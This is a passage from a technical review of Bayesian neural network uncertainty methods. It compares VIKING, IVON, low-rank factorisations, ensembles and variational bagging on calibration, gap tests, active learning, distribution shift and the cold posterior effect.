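The tuning also favoured VIKING. Fadel and colleagues tried 72 combinations of settings for VIKING and 12 for IVON. On all four datasets in the search, IVON did best with the smallest batch size, the most epochs and the highest learning rate tried, so better settings probably lay outside the range. The highest learning rate in the search was 0.001, a hundredth of the rate they used for IVON on ImageNette.

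The objectives also differed. VIKING multiplied the divergence from the prior by a small factor, $10^{-6}$ for SVHN and CIFAR-10. If the software averages the log-likelihood over examples, as is common, the correct factor for 50,000 images would be $2 \times 10^{-5}$, so VIKING's temperature was about 0.05. If the software sums the log-likelihoods instead, the temperature was even lower. IVON counted each example once and used the full divergence. Some of VIKING's advantage may therefore come from its lower temperature.

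Some of the reported ECEs are also too high to be correct. ECE cannot exceed the error rate plus the gap between average confidence and 100 per cent. On MNIST, VIKING was 99.1 per cent accurate with an average confidence of 99.2 per cent, so its ECE could be at most 0.017, but the table gives 0.096. Every ECE on MNIST exceeds its limit, as do those for SWAG and last-layer Laplace on all four datasets where the paper reports them. This may be because the formula gave every confidence bin equal weight.

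The SVHN and CIFAR-10 values for VIKING and IVON are within the limit, and a simpler comparison of accuracy with average confidence supports their direction. On CIFAR-10, IVON had an accuracy of 83.5 per cent and an average confidence of 76.3 per cent, while VIKING had an accuracy of 87.7 per cent and an average confidence of 89.3 per cent. IVON was underconfident, as one would expect from excess variance near the data.

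### Unfamiliar inputs, ensembles and cost

Fadel and colleagues measured how well the variance of the class probabilities distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones. They report the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. For networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, VIKING scored 0.90, 0.93 and 0.83 on three other datasets, and IVON scored 0.80, 0.87 and 0.74. For networks trained on MNIST, VIKING scored higher on two of the three.

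An earlier method by Miani and colleagues adds only the kernel part of the variance, after ordinary training. It beat VIKING on two of the three Fashion-MNIST tests, scoring 0.91 and 0.93, but its NLL on ordinary test images was worse, at 1.53 against VIKING's 0.33. Kernel variance may help a network recognise unfamiliar inputs, but it does not guarantee good predictions on ordinary test data.

One small regression example is relevant to in-between uncertainty because its ten points, drawn from a sine curve, leave a gap in the middle. VIKING's predictions varied more near the edges of the data and beyond, while IVON's variance was uninformative. For this example only, VIKING used the gradients of the network's output and replaced the network with a linear approximation around $\hat\theta$. With this approximation, moving the parameters within the kernel cannot change the predictions at the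 training points. Fadel and colleagues did not compare either method with HMC, so the plot shows where VIKING adds variance but not whether it adds the right amount.

The paper's appendix compares VIKING with an ensemble of five ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10 the ensemble was more accurate, at 91.9 per cent, but had a worse NLL (0.486) and ECE (0.064) than VIKING. On SVHN it was slightly more accurate, with an NLL of 0.231 and an ECE of 0.051. The Fashion-MNIST result casts doubt on this baseline, because the ensemble had an NLL of 0.670 and a single network had 0.410. Averaging class probabilities cannot give a higher NLL than the members have on average, so either the members were much worse than that network or the ensemble's NLL was calculated differently.

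The last-layer Laplace approximation, a simpler method that keeps uncertainty only in the final layer, also matched VIKING on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 89.4 per cent and an NLL of 0.406. Matching VIKING's NLL therefore did not require a correlated distribution over every weight, at least in this network.

VIKING needs one extra backward pass for each conjugate-gradient iteration, and the experiments used ten iterations per solution. Fadel and colleagues treat 50 epochs of VIKING as roughly equal in compute to 300 epochs of SGLD. Starting from an ordinarily trained network saves time, but VIKING can get stuck if that network has fully converged.

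These experiments do not isolate the effect of orientation. If we set VIKING's two variances equal, the projections cancel and the distribution becomes a mean-field Gaussian with the same variance for every weight. Training that version with the same code, starting point and temperature would show how much the kernel contributes, but the paper reports no such run.

### Distributions over low-rank factors

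*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* reduces the redundancy instead of adapting to it. It writes each weight matrix as $W = AB^{\mathsf T}$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices with independent entries, so the weights in $W$ are correlated. The networks are called singular because all the probability lies on matrices of rank $r$ or less, which have zero volume among all matrices of that size.

The theory gives conditions under which a low rank loses little. If the inputs have length at most $R$ and the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the output, replacing the best matrix $W^*$ by its closest rank-$r$ version changes the expected loss by at most

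$$L R\, \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i>r} s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ are the singular values of $W^*$, in decreasing order. The paper also derives a tighter bound on the error on new data, with a complexity term smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{r(m+n)/(mn)}$ for an $m$-by-$n$ matrix. For a 100-by-100 layer of rank 10, this factor is 0.45. In the recurrent network that the paper uses to illustrate the bound, it guarantees nothing above a rank of about 11, and the network in the main experiments has ranks of 14 and 20.

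The main experiments compare low-rank factors with mean-field Bayes by Backprop and with an ensemble of five ordinary networks. The tasks are to predict deaths in intensive care, air pollution in Beijing and the sentiment of film reviews. The unfamiliar data for these tasks come from newborn patients, Guangzhou and news articles, respectively. The table gives averages over four or five runs.

| Task and measure | Mean-field | Low-rank | Ensemble |
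| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive care, NLL | 0.401 | 0.433 | 0.300 |
| Intensive care, AUROC for unfamiliar data | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.738 |
| Air pollution, calibration error | 0.111 | 0.114 | 0.317 |
| Air pollution, AUROC for unfamiliar data | 0.492 | 0.710 | 0.730 |
| Film reviews, NLL | 0.552 | 0.527 | 0.434 |
| Film reviews, AUROC for unfamiliar data | 0.622 | 0.640 | 0.657 |

The low-rank method recognised unfamiliar data better than mean-field in all three tasks, but the difference was clearly larger than the variation between runs only in the air pollution task. On data like the training set, it did not consistently improve calibration or NLL. On film reviews, it was 80.6 per cent accurate, compared with 75.2 per cent for mean-field, and used 1.5 million parameters instead of 19.8 million.

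These gains may not come from correlations. The rank limit also restricts the mean weights and leaves far fewer parameters, so the ELBO penalises fewer redundant weights. Kurle and colleagues' argument implies that this alone could improve a mean-field fit.

Factorizing $W$ also reintroduces a version of the two-weight problem. Multiplying a column of $A$ by any non-zero number and dividing the matching column of $B$ by it leaves $W$ unchanged, and independent distributions over the factors cannot follow this curve of equivalent solutions either. A 100-by-100 matrix of rank 10 has 2,000 factor entries but only 1,900 degrees of freedom. Comparing independent and correlated distributions over the same factors would show whether this redundancy matters.

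## Consequences for the reliability of uncertainty estimates

How much an error in the predictive variance matters depends on how people use the variance. Sending the least certain cases to an expert requires the right ranking of cases, which would stay the same if every variance were multiplied by ten, whereas a 95 per cent interval needs the right width. Mean-field networks can overestimate variance near the training data, which wastes the expert's time, and underestimate it on unfamiliar inputs, which leads to confident mistakes that nobody checks. A test set that resembles the training data can reveal only the overestimation.

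### Gaps in real datasets

In their workshop paper on in-between uncertainty, Foong and colleagues tested networks with one or two hidden layers of 50 units on nine UCI regression datasets, using two kinds of test set. The standard test set was a random sample of the data. For the gap test set, they sorted the data by one input variable, held out the middle third and trained on the rest, then repeated this for every input variable.

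They included linearised Laplace, a full-covariance Laplace approximation that treats the output as a linear function of the weights when it makes predictions.

On seven datasets, mean-field and linearised Laplace did about equally well in the gap test. The table shows the NLL on the other two, Energy and Naval, for networks with one hidden layer. Naval contains measurements from ship propulsion plants. (In regression the NLL can be negative, because a probability density can exceed 1.)

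| Method | Energy, standard | Energy, gap | Naval, standard | Naval, gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network, ReLU | 1.02 | 67.8 | −5.75 | 886 |
| Single network, tanh | 1.12 | 104.5 | −5.48 | 260 |
| Mean-field, ReLU | 0.75 | 42.4 | −6.04 | 1,962 |
| Mean-field, tanh | 0.82 | 100.2 | −5.79 | 385 |
| Full-covariance variational, ReLU | 1.42 | 16.4 | −3.82 | 2.0 |
| Linearised Laplace, tanh | 0.82 | 6.5 | −6.40 | 15.7 |

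For a Gaussian prediction, a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 1,962 corresponds to a typical error of about 60 predicted standard deviations. The same method looked excellent on the standard test. Mean-field did worse on the Naval gaps than a network with no weight uncertainty. A second hidden layer reduced its NLL there to 1,119 with ReLUs and 206 with tanh units, both still far too high to be useful.

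The full-covariance result is weaker evidence that modelling correlations helps than it looks. That method also fitted the standard Naval split 2.2 nats worse, probably because it was hard to optimise. A difference of that size corresponds to predictions about nine times as wide, and widening the mean-field predictions by that factor alone would cut their gap NLL from 1,962 to about 20.

This explanation does not work for linearised Laplace, which had the best NLL on the standard Naval split and still kept the gap NLL down to 15.7. It puts a correlated Gaussian around a single solution, so it avoided the worst failures without covering many regions of the posterior. But Foong and colleagues did not test a diagonal version, so part of the gain may come from the linearisation. The Energy results are also noisy, with a standard error of 24 on the mean-field ReLU network's 42.4.

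### Choosing which points to label

In active learning, a model uses its uncertainty to choose which data points to label next. In their later paper on expressiveness, Foong and colleagues tried this on the Naval data, which has 11,934 points. Each model started with five random points, then added the point with the highest predictive variance, retrained, and repeated this 50 times. The table gives the root-mean-square error on test data, averaged over 20 runs. A model that always predicted the average would score about 1.

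| Hidden layers | Mean-field, chosen by uncertainty | Mean-field, random choice | Gaussian process, chosen by uncertainty | Gaussian process, random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

With one hidden layer, using mean-field uncertainty to choose points was far worse than ignoring it. The inputs form clusters at different distances from the origin, and the mean-field network chose no points from many of them, including all the clusters closest to the origin. It kept choosing points on the outside, as expected of a method that is too confident between data points. The Gaussian process chose points from every cluster.

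Depth helped, but less than the last row suggests. The gap between the two mean-field columns closed partly because the error from random choice rose from 0.15 to 0.32. At four layers, choosing by the network's uncertainty was no longer worse than choosing at random, but it was no better either. Exact inference in the infinite-width model reduced the error by a factor of three at every depth.

Foong and colleagues picked this dataset because they had already seen active learning fail on it, and they note that other work has often found that active learning with approximate Bayesian networks does better than random choice. The experiment therefore shows how badly active learning with these networks can fail, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

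### Why a good score need not mean a faithful posterior

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, compared ten methods with HMC on small synthetic problems. In one regression task, the training inputs lay between −4 and −1 or between 1 and 4, while the test inputs were spread evenly from −4 to 4. The network had one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units.

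HMC gave wide predictions in the gap and had a test NLL of 0.42. Probabilistic backpropagation, an older method that also uses independent Gaussians, had far too little uncertainty there but a better NLL of 0.25. The target was a smooth cubic curve, so a confident guess across the gap happened to be right. The prior allowed functions much more varied than this curve, and HMC's NLL was worse because its predictions accurately reflected that prior.

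The test outputs also seem to have had no noise. With the stated noise variance of 0.25, even a perfect model would average an NLL of 0.73 on noisy outputs, but 0.23 on noise-free ones. Noise-free test data favour narrow predictions even more.

In another task, the prior suited the data and the true function oscillated through a region with only two training points. HMC had an NLL of 1.4, and its 95 per cent intervals covered 86 per cent of the test values. Mean-field Bayes by Backprop had an NLL of 41, and its intervals covered 46 per cent. A good score is therefore evidence of a good approximation only if the model itself suits the data, which is hard to know for a large network.

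Yao and colleagues also concluded that methods designed to capture structure in the posterior did not reliably approximate it better. On the oscillating task, a Kronecker-factored Gaussian did somewhat better than mean-field, with an NLL of 27 and 64 per cent coverage. On a classification task, it did much worse, with an NLL of 2.36 against 0.43 for mean-field and 0.34 for HMC.

Even a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, fitted directly to the HMC samples for the cubic task, gave predictions that differed greatly from HMC's. This suggests that the weights depend on one another in ways no covariance matrix can describe. The samples may also have come from several regions, which one Gaussian cannot cover.

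They warn that active learning has the same weakness as test scores, because a failure could be due to the model or the inference. The Naval experiment partly avoids this, since the Gaussian process is the infinite-width version of the same kind of network.

### Benchmarks under distribution shift

Many people want Bayesian neural networks for data that differ from the training set. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) argued that tests of uncertainty are most meaningful on such data, because calibrating a network after training works well on data that match the training set but can fail under even a mild shift.

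In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods on classifying sleep stages from electrical recordings of rodents. They trained on 169 day-long recordings from ordinary laboratory mice. The shifted test data came from mice with narcolepsy, mice in other laboratories (some with a different genotype), and rats.

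The three methods that combined several separately trained networks performed best. Methods confined to one region of the posterior did less well, including both mean-field and SWAG, which models correlations between weights. Compared with using a single network, averaging over weights brought only modest gains on familiar recordings but generally improved accuracy and calibration on shifted ones. It often helped identify cases worth deferring to an expert, but not recordings on which two human scorers disagreed.

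This comparison somewhat disadvantages mean-field inference. Sørensen and colleagues started mean-field training from an ordinarily trained network, which may limit its chance of finding a region where the weights are nearly independent. They also did not test several mean-field networks combined, so the results are stronger evidence about the value of covering several regions than about factorised Gaussians.

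Other comparisons found similar results. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) used realistic shifts from the WILDS collection. According to Sørensen and colleagues' summary, methods that cover several regions often improved generalisation and calibration, though the gains depended on the task and the network. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, lists two weaknesses of variational networks: they concentrate on a single mode, and they do worse than ensembles under shift. These results don't show that ensembles are closer to the exact posterior, since HMC itself did badly on corrupted images.

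### The cold posterior effect and its explanations

If the prior and likelihood are right and inference is exact, the ordinary posterior, at a temperature of 1, should give the best predictions on average. In practice, Bayesian networks often predict better at a lower temperature. Researchers disagree about the cause of this "cold posterior effect".

Some researchers attribute the problem to the likelihood. The creators of image datasets usually select and clean their images, which leaves fewer ambiguous cases than the standard likelihood assumes. For example, if an image enters the dataset only when several people agree on its label, that label provides as much evidence as several independent observations, and a model that treats it as one observation will be too uncertain.

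Data augmentation is another possible cause of the cold posterior effect. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* found that it caused most of the effect in its experiments. Nabarro and colleagues later found that the effect can persist even when the model treats augmentation in a principled way.

Others attribute the cold posterior effect to the prior. An independent Gaussian prior on every weight is convenient, but it may favour implausible functions. Fortuin and colleagues found that priors with heavier tails could improve predictions and weaken the effect when they sampled the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo. With mean-field inference, the choice of prior made little difference.

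The remaining explanation is the approximation: cooling may simply correct the excess variance near the data that Odgers and colleagues found in linear regression.

*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* compared the roles of the prior and the approximation in November 2026. Two of its three authors, Odgers and Fortuin, also worked on the linear theory. The experiments used convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, all trained without data augmentation. They covered seven inference methods, combined with four shapes of prior and temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$.

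The inference method had a large effect on the results, while the shape of the prior had almost none. Bayes by Backprop and IVON, the two mean-field methods, had a pronounced cold posterior effect and the weakest overall results, even at their best temperatures. The strongest were particle methods, which train a set of networks together and use a repulsive term to keep them apart. They were also less sensitive to temperature.

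The effect appeared without augmentation, so augmentation cannot be its only cause. All the methods used the same data and likelihood, so a wrong likelihood alone does not explain why the effect was much stronger for some of them. But a small set of particles has little spread within each region, so changing the temperature can have little effect there. The set may therefore be stable because it represents little of the posterior's width, rather than because it represents the width correctly.

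The study does not isolate the effect of correlations between weights either. Its Laplace approximation also used a diagonal curvature matrix, so every Gaussian method in the comparison was diagonal and confined to one region, while the particles could cover several. Settings were chosen by validation accuracy within a limited tuning budget. For IVON, the study varied only the learning rate, learning-rate schedule and batch size, although IVON's calibration also depends strongly on the starting value of its curvature estimate. The study tested the shape of the prior but not its scale, and only on data that resembled the training set.

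### Cooling, tempering and the limits of one temperature

People use "temperature" for two different changes to the posterior, which differ in whether the prior keeps its full strength. The ELBO has three parts: the expected log-likelihood, the expected log-prior, and the entropy $H(q)$, which rewards a wide distribution. Tempering the likelihood at temperature $T$ is equivalent to maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid \theta)] + T\,\big(\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\theta)] + H(q)\big)$$

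while cooling the whole posterior is equivalent to maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid \theta)] + \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\theta)] + T\,H(q)$$

Suppose a weight has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and we observe the value 2 with noise variance 1.

| Posterior | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact, $T = 1$ | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Likelihood tempered, $T = 0.1$ | 1.82 | 0.09 |
| Whole posterior cooled, $T = 0.1$ | 1.00 | 0.05 |

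Tempering counts the observation ten times, which moves the mean towards the data, whereas cooling only narrows the distribution. If the prior is Gaussian, we can get the cooled posterior from software that tempers the likelihood if we also multiply the prior variance by $T$.

Odgers and colleagues recommend tempering when the effect comes from a wrong prior, a wrong likelihood or data augmentation, and cooling when the aim is to bring a mean-field approximation closer to the exact posterior.

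Neither change can correct a mean-field network's uncertainty at every input. Near a trained solution, the output is roughly linear in the weights, so cooling multiplies the predictive variance by about the same factor everywhere. In the two-cluster experiments of Foong and colleagues, the standard deviation was often ten times too small in the gap between the clusters and somewhat too large at the clusters. A temperature of about 100 would correct the gap, but it would also make the standard deviation at the clusters ten times larger. The same conflict arose in linear regression.

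A temperature can do little for active learning, because multiplying all the variances by one factor leaves their order unchanged. The algorithm would still choose the same point next.

*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* recommends choosing an inference method first and then tuning the temperature on validation data. This is sensible for predictions on data similar to the validation set, but that set contains no evidence about how reliable the uncertainty estimates are in gaps in the training data or under distribution shift.

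### Ensembles of factorised networks

Combining several mean-field networks adds variance from the disagreement between their mean predictions, which adjusting a temperature cannot do. The networks can agree at the data and disagree in a gap between data regions, so this variance can appear where a single network has too little. Foong and colleagues' variance limit for networks with one hidden layer applies to each member but not to the combination, because the combination's weights are no longer independent.

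Yao and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles gave good uncertainty estimates when their members were dissimilar and poor ones when training led to very similar networks, which can happen even when the members start from different random weights.

If the members of an ensemble already disagree, giving each one its own distribution over weights may add little. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) compared plain ensembles with ensembles in which each member had a Gaussian or more flexible distribution around its trained weights. They trained each network 30 times and built ensembles of up to 20 members for image classification, sentiment classification and molecular property prediction. The table gives the average rank by test log-likelihood among five methods, where 1 is best.

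| Members | Ordinary networks | SWA (averaged weights only) | SWAG (averaged weights and covariance) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

SWAG's covariance clearly helped a single network, but it made results worse for ensembles of ten or more members on test data like the training data. SWA and SWAG have the same centres, so the difference between them comes from the covariance. All the methods had similar accuracy, so they differed mainly in their predicted probabilities.

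Jordahn and colleagues report the same overall pattern for IVON, which has a diagonal covariance. This is consistent with Shen and colleagues' result that five IVON posteriors had a lower NLL than five ordinary networks, because the advantage of plain ensembles appeared at larger ensemble sizes. One plausible reason is that disagreement among many members already supplies enough variance near the data, and any more makes the predictions underconfident.

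On unfamiliar data the order reversed. Ensembles with distributions around their members did slightly better than plain ones, but often did worse on familiar data. So for someone who has the compute for 20 networks and expects familiar inputs, leaving out the Gaussians may matter more than choosing between diagonal and correlated ones. That choice matters more for a single network, sometimes a great deal, as the Naval gap results show.

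### Variational bagging

The members of an ensemble can also differ because each is fitted to different data. In *Variational bagging*, Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025) draw several bootstrap samples (random samples with replacement) from the training set, fit a mean-field posterior to each, and average the resulting distributions. Every fit has a diagonal covariance, but the means vary between samples. If two parameters can compensate for each other, their means tend to move in opposite directions, so the averaged distribution has the correlation that each fit lacks.

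Their main theorem gives the covariance of the average when there are many observations. Let $n$ be the number of observations and $M$ the size of each bootstrap sample. For models without latent variables, it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{M}\Big[\mathrm{diag}(V)^{-1} + V^{-1} D V^{-1}\Big]$$

Here $V$ is the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood for one observation, and $D$ is the covariance of the gradient of that negative log-likelihood. The first term is the usual mean-field covariance. The second comes from the variation in the means and is the correct covariance for the best-fitting parameters, even if the model is wrong. With $M = n$, the bagged covariance is therefore the correct one plus the mean-field covariance. Fan and colleagues prove that the resulting credible regions are not overconfident in the limit of many observations.

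To remove the excess for a correct model, they suggest halving the diagonal entries of the bagged covariance. This correction is exact only if the parameters are uncorrelated, because otherwise the mean-field variances are smaller than the true ones. In their example, two parameters have a correlation of 0.5 and, in units of $1/n$, a true variance of 1 and a mean-field variance of 0.75. The bagged variance is therefore 1.75, and halving it gives 0.875 instead of 1. For two parameters with equal variances and a correlation above about 0.73, the corrected matrix would have a negative variance in one direction. Using the covariance of the fitted means alone avoids this problem.

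The theorem applies to models in which the data determine a single best setting of the parameters and $V$ is invertible. Overparameterised networks violate both conditions. The earlier two-weight regression shows how bagging can fail in such cases. All its inputs lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, so every bootstrap sample leaves the difference between the weights undetermined, and the fitted means never vary in that direction. The bagged variance in that direction therefore stays at 0.09 when it should be 1, which is still overconfident. Along the line, the variance was already too large, and bagging raises it from 0.09 to about 0.13 when it should be 0.05.

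In a neural network, different starting points and different bootstrap samples may still lead to different functions in a gap, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Fan and colleagues prove another result for a broader class of models, including nonparametric ones. It gives the rate at which the bagged posterior concentrates around the true distribution of the data, under conditions on the prior, the model's complexity and the variational family. It does not establish whether the intervals have the right width.

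Bagging slightly improved the coverage of mean-field intervals in tests on regression networks with one to three hidden layers. The tests used ten bootstrap samples, each twice the size of the original dataset. The networks assumed Gaussian noise, but the real noise had heavier tails. Nominal 95 per cent intervals covered 92.9 to 93.8 per cent of the observations with ordinary mean-field inference and 94.6 to 95.7 per cent with bagging. However, coverage was measured on the original data, where the width of an interval depends mostly on the estimated noise. The tests did not include a held-out gap or shifted data.
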